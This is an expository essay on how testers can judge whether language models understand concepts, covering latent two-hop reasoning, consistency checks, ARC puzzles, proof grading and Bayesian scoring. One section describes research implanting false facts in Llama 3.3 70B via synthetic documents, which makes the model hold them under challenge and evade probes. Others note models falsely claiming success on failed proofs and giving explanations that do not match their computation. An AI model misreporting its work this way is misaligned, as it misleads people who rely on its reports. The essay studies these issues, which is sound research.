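To say which city Russ's spouse was born in without first writing the spouse's name, a model has to identify the spouse and then find the birthplace. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with 693 invented couples. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts about every couple, but included the combined question for 450 couples and not for the other 243.

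The models could recall the separate facts about those 243 couples. They also did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Small changes to the experiment gave very different results. The models could combine two invented facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that tests with invented facts can hide this ability, while tests with real facts can exaggerate it because the two facts may have appeared together in training.

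*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In these models, the lower layers found the intermediate item, such as the spouse, and the upper layers then had to use it to look up the second fact. The upper layers learned to do this only for facts that had served as the second step of a combined question during training. When a fact had appeared only on its own, the lower layers had looked it up and the upper layers had only passed on the answer.

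This would explain why writing helps. Once the model has written the spouse's name, the name is part of the text, so the model can look up the birthplace from the first layer onwards. Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit without having the model write anything, by sending the intermediate result through the same layers a second time. The model had stored the facts, but in a form that it could retrieve from words and not from its own intermediate results. The models were tiny, so the explanation may not hold for commercial ones.

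Larger models have become better at combining real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, reports results on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (radon, because he died at 86). Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% when the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which presumably gave it room for more computation. According to the post, there is no official way to turn off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning.

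A score of 60% doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini has trouble combining facts. If it could recall each fact immediately 77% of the time, and the recalls were independent, it would recall both 0.77² ≈ 59% of the time. *ImplicitHop* (2026) avoids this problem by using facts that the models know. Three large models with reasoning switched off answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, the same models got at least 94% right, even with three steps. So the models could combine facts given in the prompt, but often failed to combine facts they knew from memory.

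Smaller models may fail to connect facts even when the prompt contains them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models with up to 8 billion parameters three birth years and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year of birth. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of that advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied the facts. These models had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. They scored about 60% on the MMLU benchmark, which evidently doesn't require this skill.

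### Looking for contradictions

A tester can find contradictions without an answer key. If A and B are any two statements, a consistent set of probabilities must satisfy

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A and B) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(A or B).

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia and, in a separate conversation, a 25% probability that it isn't. The total is 115%, so at least one answer is wrong. If the model bet according to these numbers, it would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Canberra is the capital and 25 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model would lose 15 cents whatever the capital is.

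Categories impose similar constraints. If it is plausible that a child likes marmalade, it is also plausible that a person likes food. Porada (2025) found in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that systems built on language models were inconsistent in judging whether an event was plausible when its description was made more general or more specific. The experiments date from 2021 and used models such as RoBERTa, so they don't show how often current models do this.

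People often contradict themselves too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about a politically active woman, and most judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They surely knew what a bank teller was, but they broke the rule that A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. One contradiction therefore shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the test-taker lacks the concepts involved.

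### Changing one fact

A model could pass all these tests by learning each answer separately. To rule this out, researchers can change one fact in a model and see whether the answers that depend on it change too. They call these changes ripple effects. For example, if they change Australia's capital from Canberra to Melbourne, the model's answer to which state surrounds the capital should change from New South Wales to Victoria, but its answer to which state surrounds Canberra should still be New South Wales.

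Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model takes in a false fact. They implanted 24 of them, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were believable, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, and some contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In another, bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

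- **Prompting:** They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the fact, and used the one that worked best.
- **Mechanistic editing:** They directly altered the parameters that link a subject to a fact, for example changing the cake temperature from 350°F to 450°F.
- **Synthetic documents:** They trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

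Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the false fact affected related tasks. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Changes made by mechanistic editing usually did not spread to these tasks. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well, except with the most absurd facts.

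Next they challenged the implanted facts by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Having the models reason for longer made little difference. In one transcript, a model mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F.

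The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. For this they used a smaller model implanted with 20 false and 20 true facts. The probes missed the most believable falsehoods, including all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the rest.

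Some of the apparent ripple effects may be simple recall. The synthetic documents drew on a long description of a world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. If a document mentioned stricter burn precautions in bakeries, the model didn't have to work them out from the temperature. The long description was useful because stating the false fact alone often leaves its consequences unclear. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, whether the Earth's year had a different length would depend on what else changed. A cleaner test would leave certain consequences out of the documents and ask only about those.

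The model also gave contradictory answers about the inverse cube law, depending on the task. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why. The force between the sun and a planet is

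F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with a typical squared error thousands of times smaller than that from assuming the planet stayed where it was.

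Vafa and colleagues then gave the model the correct forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, they took the model's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found a different formula for each. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

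To test for this kind of failure more generally, they devised the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when a few examples fit many. The board game Othello provides a simple case, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board:

1. The tester chooses the underlying state that a model ought to track, which in Othello is the position of the pieces.
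2. The tester assigns each board a 0 or a 1 at random and labels 100 sequences of moves accordingly.
3. The tester trains a copy of the model on those 100 examples and records its predictions for other sequences.
4. The tester repeats this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. The tester compares the predictions for pairs of sequences. Two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, and two that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

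The last step gives two scores:

respecting the state = P(same prediction, if the boards are the same)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction, if the boards differ).

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. After training on Othello games, a transformer, the standard design for language models, chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. But it scored only 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it had learned little more about the board than it needed to predict a move. For the orbits, where the state varies continuously, they used a version of the probe that compares the model with one that has direct access to the masses, positions and velocities. The orbit model did badly on this too.

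The Othello results are harder to interpret than they look, because training on games evidently taught the model something useful about the board that the probe's scores didn't reflect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe, better than the trained one. But when Vafa and colleagues taught both to identify which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%.

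Another objection to the orbit experiment is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, because the simulated planets don't pull on one another. No model could work out m₂, and therefore the size of the force, from the path alone. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law had the masses as input. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by revealing two forces from each test system, and a model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also produced a nonsensical law. The objection doesn't apply to the first experiment, where they scaled the forces so that the largest in each system was 1 and the model needed only the sun's direction and distance.

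They ran a smaller test on three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they supplied 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. Anyone who thought of Newton's law could have calculated every missing value from one known value, because the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In the example they print, the planet moves from about 27.0 to 25.6 units from the sun, so the force should grow by a factor of (27.0 ÷ 25.6)² ≈ 1.11.

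But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention that they were forces. All three models can surely state Newton's law, so the test shows that they didn't recognise where it applied. This is still a gap in understanding, but a narrower one than not knowing the law. Repeating the test with the numbers labelled as forces would show how much of the failure came from not recognising that the law applied. The full probe requires training 100 copies of a model, which Vafa and colleagues couldn't do with commercial models.

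### Scoring linked questions together

Most testers can't retrain a model, but they can ask it sets of linked questions about many facts and count how often it gets a whole set right. Suppose they ask five questions about each fact besides the direct one, and the model answers each of the five correctly for 80% of facts. If its successes are independent, it will get all five right for 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of facts. If its knowledge is all or nothing, it will get all five right for 80% of facts and all five wrong for the rest. Average accuracy is 80% in both cases, so testers need to count complete sets to distinguish them.

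Differences in difficulty can imitate integration, however. Suppose half the facts are so famous that the model gets every question about them right, and half are so obscure that it gets each question right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Its average is still 80%, but it gets all five right for

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54%

of the facts. This is well above 33%, although no answer about a fact depends on any other.

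| How the model gets its answers | Each question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, all facts equally hard | 80% | 33% |
| Independently, half the facts easy and half hard | 80% | 54% |
| All or nothing for each fact | 80% | 80% |

A tester can check for this by building artificial sets in which each of the five questions is about a different fact of similar difficulty. In the middle case, the model would also get all five right in 54% of the artificial sets, which would show that the links between questions made no difference. If its knowledge were integrated, the model would get all five right more often in the real sets than in the artificial ones.

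The method also stops working as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that answers each of the five questions correctly 98% of the time must get all five right for between 90% and 98% of facts, and independent answers would already give about 90%. At 100% accuracy, a model is perfectly consistent even if it has only memorised the answers. Rising consistency may therefore just reflect rising accuracy. Diskind and colleagues checked for this and found that reasoning in other languages increased the agreement between models' answers across languages by more than the gain in accuracy could explain.

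Answers can also be consistent but false. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false baking documents would give 450°F as the usual temperature for a cake, use it in software for an oven and account for it in a bakery's budget. A tester who checked only whether these answers agreed would give the model a high score, so at least one answer has to be checked against how cakes are actually baked.

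## Examining the model's reasons and inner workings

Even when a model's answers are consistent and correct, a tester may want to know how it arrived at them, because the method determines how it will answer new questions. Suppose a puzzle gives three examples, each of which removes one shape from a picture, and the removed shape is always both the smallest and the one at the top. Someone who has learned to remove the smallest shape and someone who has learned to remove the top one will give the same answers until they see a picture whose top shape is not the smallest. Similarly, a model in the orbit experiment could predict where planets would go without having learned Newton's law.

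A tester can examine a rule or proof that the model gives as part of its answer, the reasoning it writes before answering, or the computation inside the network. Rules and written reasoning are easy to read, but the model generates them like any other text, and they may not describe what it did. Examining the computation avoids this problem, but researchers have to interpret billions of numbers.

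### Rules for coloured grids

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents a simpler collection built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, which makes 480 puzzles.

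Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for the finished grid and for the rule behind it. In one version the models read each grid as rows of digits, with a digit for each colour, and in another they saw images. For comparison, the researchers used grids and rules that people had produced in the 2023 study. They sorted the rules into three categories:

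- **Intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the puzzle is about.
- **Unintended:** the rule fits the examples but relies on something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

One puzzle shows rows of coloured cells, and the answer is always the colour in the middle. A human participant gave this rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits, which stand for colours, that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This fits the examples and gives the right answer for the test grid, but the digits are arbitrary, so the rule could fail if someone numbered the colours differently.

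The table shows how often each solver produced the right grid and what kind of rule came with it. The models read digits and could write and run programs.

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
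| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The accuracy of o3's grids also varied with the kind of rule it stated. Of its wrong grids, 52% came with an unintended rule and 9% with the intended one. Combined with the figures in the table, this means o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. We would expect such a difference if unintended rules fail on new grids, though some of it may arise because hard puzzles make shortcuts more likely.

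### How fair the comparison with people is

The human figure of 7% is uncertain because, for nearly 19% of the correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those grids out raises the figure to about 9%. If all of their rules had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

Moskvichev and colleagues also collected the human data in a way that favours people. They asked for a rule only after someone had solved the puzzle, so there are no human rules for wrong grids. They excluded 55 participants who gave empty or nonsensical explanations, which was a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but no model was excluded for giving bad explanations.

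The people tested also saw pictures instead of digits, so they couldn't have used the digits as a shortcut. Nobody has tested whether people who read the grids as digits would find the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that their main point doesn't depend on how people would do with digits. Others had taken models' high scores on the digit version as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the rules the models stated undermine that inference.

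The rules also led to an experiment that replaced the digits with symbols such as ? and &, which should lower accuracy if models use the digits' numerical values. In a preliminary test on ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This doesn't prove that the model was doing arithmetic on the colours, because unusual symbols may simply be harder for it to read. But a solver that treated the digits only as labels should have lost little accuracy.

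The three main models date from 2025. When the researchers repeated 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's stated rule fell into the same category every time in only 54% to 56% of cases. A stated rule is therefore better evidence about one response than about how the model generally behaves.

### When the rule is better than the answer

With images, the score instead understated how often the models gave the intended rule. o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but the right grid for only 29.2%. When it gave the intended rule, it still got the grid wrong about half the time. Claude gave the intended rule for 14.4% of the puzzles and the right grid for 6.9%, while Gemini's rates were 23.5% and 5.8%.

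Much of the models' difficulty was visual. They often misjudged the size of a grid, put a shape slightly out of place or confused two colours. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's. When o3 could use image-processing software, its score rose from 5.6% to the 29.2% mentioned above.

Switching the puzzles from digits to images lowered o3's score by 46 percentage points, but the share of puzzles on which it stated the intended rule fell only from about 57% to 40%. A tester who looked only at the answer grids would have overestimated o3's understanding with digits and underestimated it with images.

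### Rules written as programs

A computer can run a rule written as a program, whereas people can disagree about what a rule in ordinary English means. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write the rule for each of 400 ARC puzzles as a program, then ran each program on hundreds of fresh examples. In separate conversations, the models also had to judge whether examples followed the rule, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

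The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the new tasks on only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop comes from requiring a pass on every task, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

Beger and colleagues tested how much the variety of tasks helped expose failures by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least one task in 25.5% of trials when given five different kinds of task, and in 20.2% when given five of the same kind. Variety exposed some extra failures, but most would have appeared if the researchers had asked more questions of the same kind.

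The paper also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct and its response to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a response that breaks the true rule has to disagree with any program that follows it. The agreement isn't zero, presumably because the researchers counted a program as correct if it handled the puzzle's own examples, and some of those programs fail on other grids. The mistakes themselves matter more than the agreement rate, because models made them on puzzles whose rule they could write down.

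### Grading proofs instead of answers

In mathematics, a proof sets out the reasons for an answer in a form that others can check. A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how little a right answer can mean without one. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) ÷ (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. If n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1) ÷ 3, which is a whole number only when k is even. That one line rules out every odd k. Anyone who then tries k = 2 with a few values of n will guess that all even numbers work, and they do. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving it.

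In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt each of the six problems from this competition four times. Two experts graded every solution out of seven points. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven models scored below 5%. On the problem above, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only "2" as its final answer, perhaps because its training had rewarded single boxed answers.

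The models also often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, which can be enough to find an answer but doesn't prove it. People who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models nearly always claimed success.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) more directly measured the gap between correct answers and valid proofs, using competition problems that have a final answer. When they also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger gap. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the study's problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions were also sound at every step. The size of the gap depends on the model, the type of problem and the strictness of the grading.

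These scores are now out of date. Google's Deep Think solved one of the harder 2025 olympiad problems within a few months, and Epoch AI (2025) argued that weaker models had already had most of the ability they needed. A year later, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). That score calls for some caution because three AI models graded the test, and in 2025 o3-mini had given its own solutions 19.5 points where experts gave 0.9. But models also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so lenient grading can't explain most of the improvement.

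Model graders are still less reliable than experts at awarding partial credit. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes AI judges that gave points for any coherent mathematics, even if it was irrelevant to the problem. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and had 20 models grade them. No model agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

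Experts don't always agree either. In that study, they gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Deciding only whether a proof is right seems to be easier. Judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of proofs, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. GPT-5 did about as well as the judges.

Research-level proofs take longer to grade and leave more room for judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test in which paid experts spent two days reviewing proofs by AI systems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as mathematics journals do, and some proofs were borderline.

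### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Machine-checked proofs, such as those in Lean, avoid the problem of lenient graders. In 2025 few models could write one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many university competition problems in ordinary language as the best specialised system solved in Lean. A model that failed to write a formal proof then might only have lacked fluency in Lean. By November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's community certified as correct.

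Lean can verify that a model's proof is correct, but not that the model knows why the theorem is true. For example, a model could prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 to 99 by checking all 100 cases. It could also factor n² + n into n(n + 1) and point out that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Lean would accept both proofs, but only the second explains why the claim is true and would also work for n = 100.

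A theorem about infinitely many cases can't be proved by listing them, so any proof must contain some general argument. The model may still have found that argument by trial and error. A tester can check whether it grasps the idea by asking another question that the same idea would answer, such as whether n³ − n is always divisible by 3. It is, because n³ − n is the product of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1.

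### Reasons that don't match the computation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, even when a question doesn't call for a proof. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) had three small models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge step by step. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning.

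The percentage depends heavily on how Advani defined "flawed". AI judges gave each step a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a ten-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.9 and passes, even if that step invalidates the whole solution. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

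A more basic problem is that a model may get its answer one way and write an explanation that describes another. In an example from the paper, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then gives the answer as 12. That answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written calculation can't have produced it.

A model's explanation can also be sound without describing what the model did. Researchers at Anthropic give an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To trace how the model added 36 and 59, they built a simplified copy of the network with parts that are easier to interpret, then followed which parts influenced the answer. One path estimated the sum, and another used the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be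 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and it learned to add because training rewarded correct sums. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation, so the model need not have been lying. People have similar trouble explaining skills they never learned as rules. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few can give the rule they are following.

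This example limits what a tester can conclude from the ConceptARC rules. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's own grid, and it did more than 90% of the time in every setting they examined, so the rules were probably related to the answers. But the account of carrying the 1 would have passed the same check, since that method also gives 95.

Tracing the computation also has limits. It relies on a simplified copy that only approximates the original network, and it gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

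### Whether an unfamiliar method counts against understanding

The model in the addition study may understand addition even though it doesn't add the way people are taught to. Many people would work out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, and nobody takes that as a sign that they don't understand addition. If understanding means applying a concept correctly across the cases it covers, we should judge a method by the cases in which it fails.

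Carrying works for numbers of any length, but combining an estimate with the last digit works only if the estimate is close enough to leave one possible answer. For 4,736 + 2,859, knowing that the sum is between 7,550 and 7,649 and ends in 5 would leave ten possible answers. A model that relied on this method alone would start to fail as the numbers got longer, so a tester who knows about the method can try adding longer numbers next.

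Some evidence also favours the model. The part of the network that handles adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in other kinds of text, such as a citation in which the model had to work out the year from the volume number. If the model had memorised "36 + 59 = 95" as a string of characters, we would not expect the same part to be active there.

The unintended rules in ConceptARC should be judged the same way. Calling a rule unintended means only that the puzzle's designers had a different one in mind, and a few examples can never exclude every other rule. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This is a reasonable guess, because the shapes on top hide part of the one below, and it works for all of that puzzle's test grids. But it would fail if the shape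 on top were a hollow square. That failure, rather than the rule's strangeness, is evidence that Claude lacked the concept of one thing lying on top of another, or at least didn't use it here.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied models' answers and inner workings on a much larger set of puzzles. They wrote a program that generates tasks by combining an arrangement of shapes, a way of selecting some of them and an operation on the selected shapes, such as recolouring or moving them. They used it to create ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Each task has three examples and ten test grids. They reviewed all 1,600 tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

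They tested only models whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. Each task had ten grids, and the model solved at least one on 93.2% of tasks but all ten on only 23.2%.

The figure would have been about 1% (0.635¹⁰) if successes were independent and the tasks equally hard, and about 63% if the model had mastered each rule either completely or not at all. The real figure is in between, so the model evidently had the whole rule for some tasks and only part of it for others.

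The 23% may still underestimate how often the model had the rule, because a single wrong cell makes a grid wrong. A model that had the rule for 40% of tasks and completed each grid correctly 95% of the time would solve all ten grids on about 24% of tasks (0.40 × 0.95¹⁰). Without results for people on the same puzzles, it is hard to tell how many such errors to allow for.

To look inside the models, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the network's activity just after it had read a task's three examples. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, which serves as the model's representation of the task. They then compared tasks in threes. For a given task, they took another with the same operation and a third with a different one, and checked which was closer:

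separation = P(the task with the same label is closer than the task with a different label).

A separation of 50% is what chance would give. They made the same calculation for concepts, for arrangements of shapes and for ways of selecting them. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where operations stood out most, the results were:

| Tasks that share … | Separation |
|---|---|
| the operation, such as recolouring | 73.4% |
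| the intended concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| the arrangement of shapes | 62.5% |
| the way of selecting shapes | 57.7% |

Tasks with the same operation might be close together in the model's representations just because their grids look alike. When the researchers compared only tasks with similar-looking grids, the separation between operations fell slightly, to 71.6%. Visual features alone gave about 60%. The model's representations therefore contain information about the operation beyond those visual features.

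A model that groups tasks by operation may still grasp the intended concepts. It has to distinguish moving shapes from recolouring them in order to produce a grid. The concept and operation labels also overlap. Eight of the 16 concepts, including "move to boundary", describe changes to the grid, so some of the separation by concept may be separation by operation.

The grouping also doesn't prove that the model uses this information. A program that sorts photographs by date tends to group them by place as well, because people take many pictures on the same trip, but it uses only the date. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They suggest shifting the representation of one task towards a group with a different operation and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If the model began moving shapes that it should have recoloured, that would show that its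 answers depend on this part of the representation.

Even that result would concern only the operation. To solve an "inside and outside" puzzle, a model also has to select the right shapes, and the separation for selection was the weakest of the four. A model could represent "recolour something" well and still recolour the shapes outside the box instead of those inside it.

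## Combining the results into a judgement

A tester who has run several of these checks still has to turn the results into one conclusion. An invented case shows how. The question is whether a model understands conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B).

The model has answered all ten questions in a textbook quiz correctly, choosing from four options each time. One question resembles a problem in *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's parts and machine B makes the other 40%. 5% of A's parts and 3% of B's are defective. If a part is defective, how likely is it that A made it? In every 1,000 parts, A makes 30 defective ones and B makes 12, so the answer is 30 ÷ 42, or 5/7.

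The tester has worked through the quiz and found no errors in the answer key. The tester wants to judge whether the model understands conditional probability as an introductory course teaches it, including how to apply it in unfamiliar situations, and starts with even odds that it does.

### What the ten answers are worth

A model that understands the subject answers each question correctly 95% of the time. A model that doesn't may have memorised the question, in which case it also answers correctly 95% of the time, or it may have to guess:

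P(right, if the model does not understand) = m × 0.95 + (1 − m) × g.

Here m is the chance that the model has memorised the question and g is the chance of guessing right, which is 25%. If the quiz has been on the web for years, m might be 60%. The formula gives 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.4. If the tester wrote the quiz last week, m might be only 5%, to allow for near-copies of old questions, and the ratio is about 3.3.

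| Chance that the model memorised each question | Ratio for one right answer | Ratio for ten, if independent | Ratio for ten, if they carry the information of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 33 | 3 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 169,000 | 37 |

The last two columns differ greatly, so the tester has to decide how independent the ten questions are. The other inputs are uncertain too, and the 60% is little more than a guess. A tester could estimate some of these numbers from the answers of many models. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a standard model from educational testing, in which each question has its own chance of a slip and of a lucky guess.

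### Why ten questions can count as three

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent once we know whether the model understands. Quiz questions rarely meet this condition. A model that has learned a routine for factory problems will get every factory problem right, so a second correct answer adds little evidence. Models also tend to memorise questions in batches, because a web page that contains one of the quiz questions probably contains the rest.

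Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much related questions increase the standard error on real benchmarks. One of them, MGSM, asks the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's average score. Allowing for the link between versions of the same problem raised it to 1.62 points, 1.88 times as large. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so ten versions of a problem carried about as much information as 10 ÷ 1.88² ≈ 2.8 separate problems.

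The general formula for n related questions is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where ρ is the correlation between answers to questions in the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits the expression in brackets to the statistician Leslie Kish. If ρ is 0.26, ten questions count as three.

Kish's formula concerns the precision of an average, so using three as the exponent of a likelihood ratio is only a rough correction. It can be too generous. Suppose the model has memorised either the whole quiz or none of it. A model that understands gets all ten right 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and so does one that has memorised the quiz. Lucky guessing almost never produces ten right answers, so the ratio is

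0.60 ÷ (m × 0.60) = 1 ÷ m.

That is 1.7 if m is 60% and 20 if m is 5%. Adding more questions from the same page would not raise it.

In this case the quiz is old, and the tester settles on a ratio of 3 (2.85 before rounding). Ten right answers out of ten raise the probability that the model understands from 50% to 74%.

### Adding the other checks

The tester next changes the factory problem so that A makes only 1% of the parts. *DIAG* uses this change to expose models that compare the defect rates and ignore how many parts each machine makes. Such a model answers 62.5% to both versions, but the right answer to the new one is about 1.7%. The model being tested gets it right. A model that had only learned a formula for factory problems might do so too, so this result doesn't show whether the tested model understands the problem.

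The tester then asks, in separate conversations, for the overall chance that a part is defective and for the figures that determine it. These should satisfy the law of total probability. In the original problem,

P(defective) = 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 4.2%.

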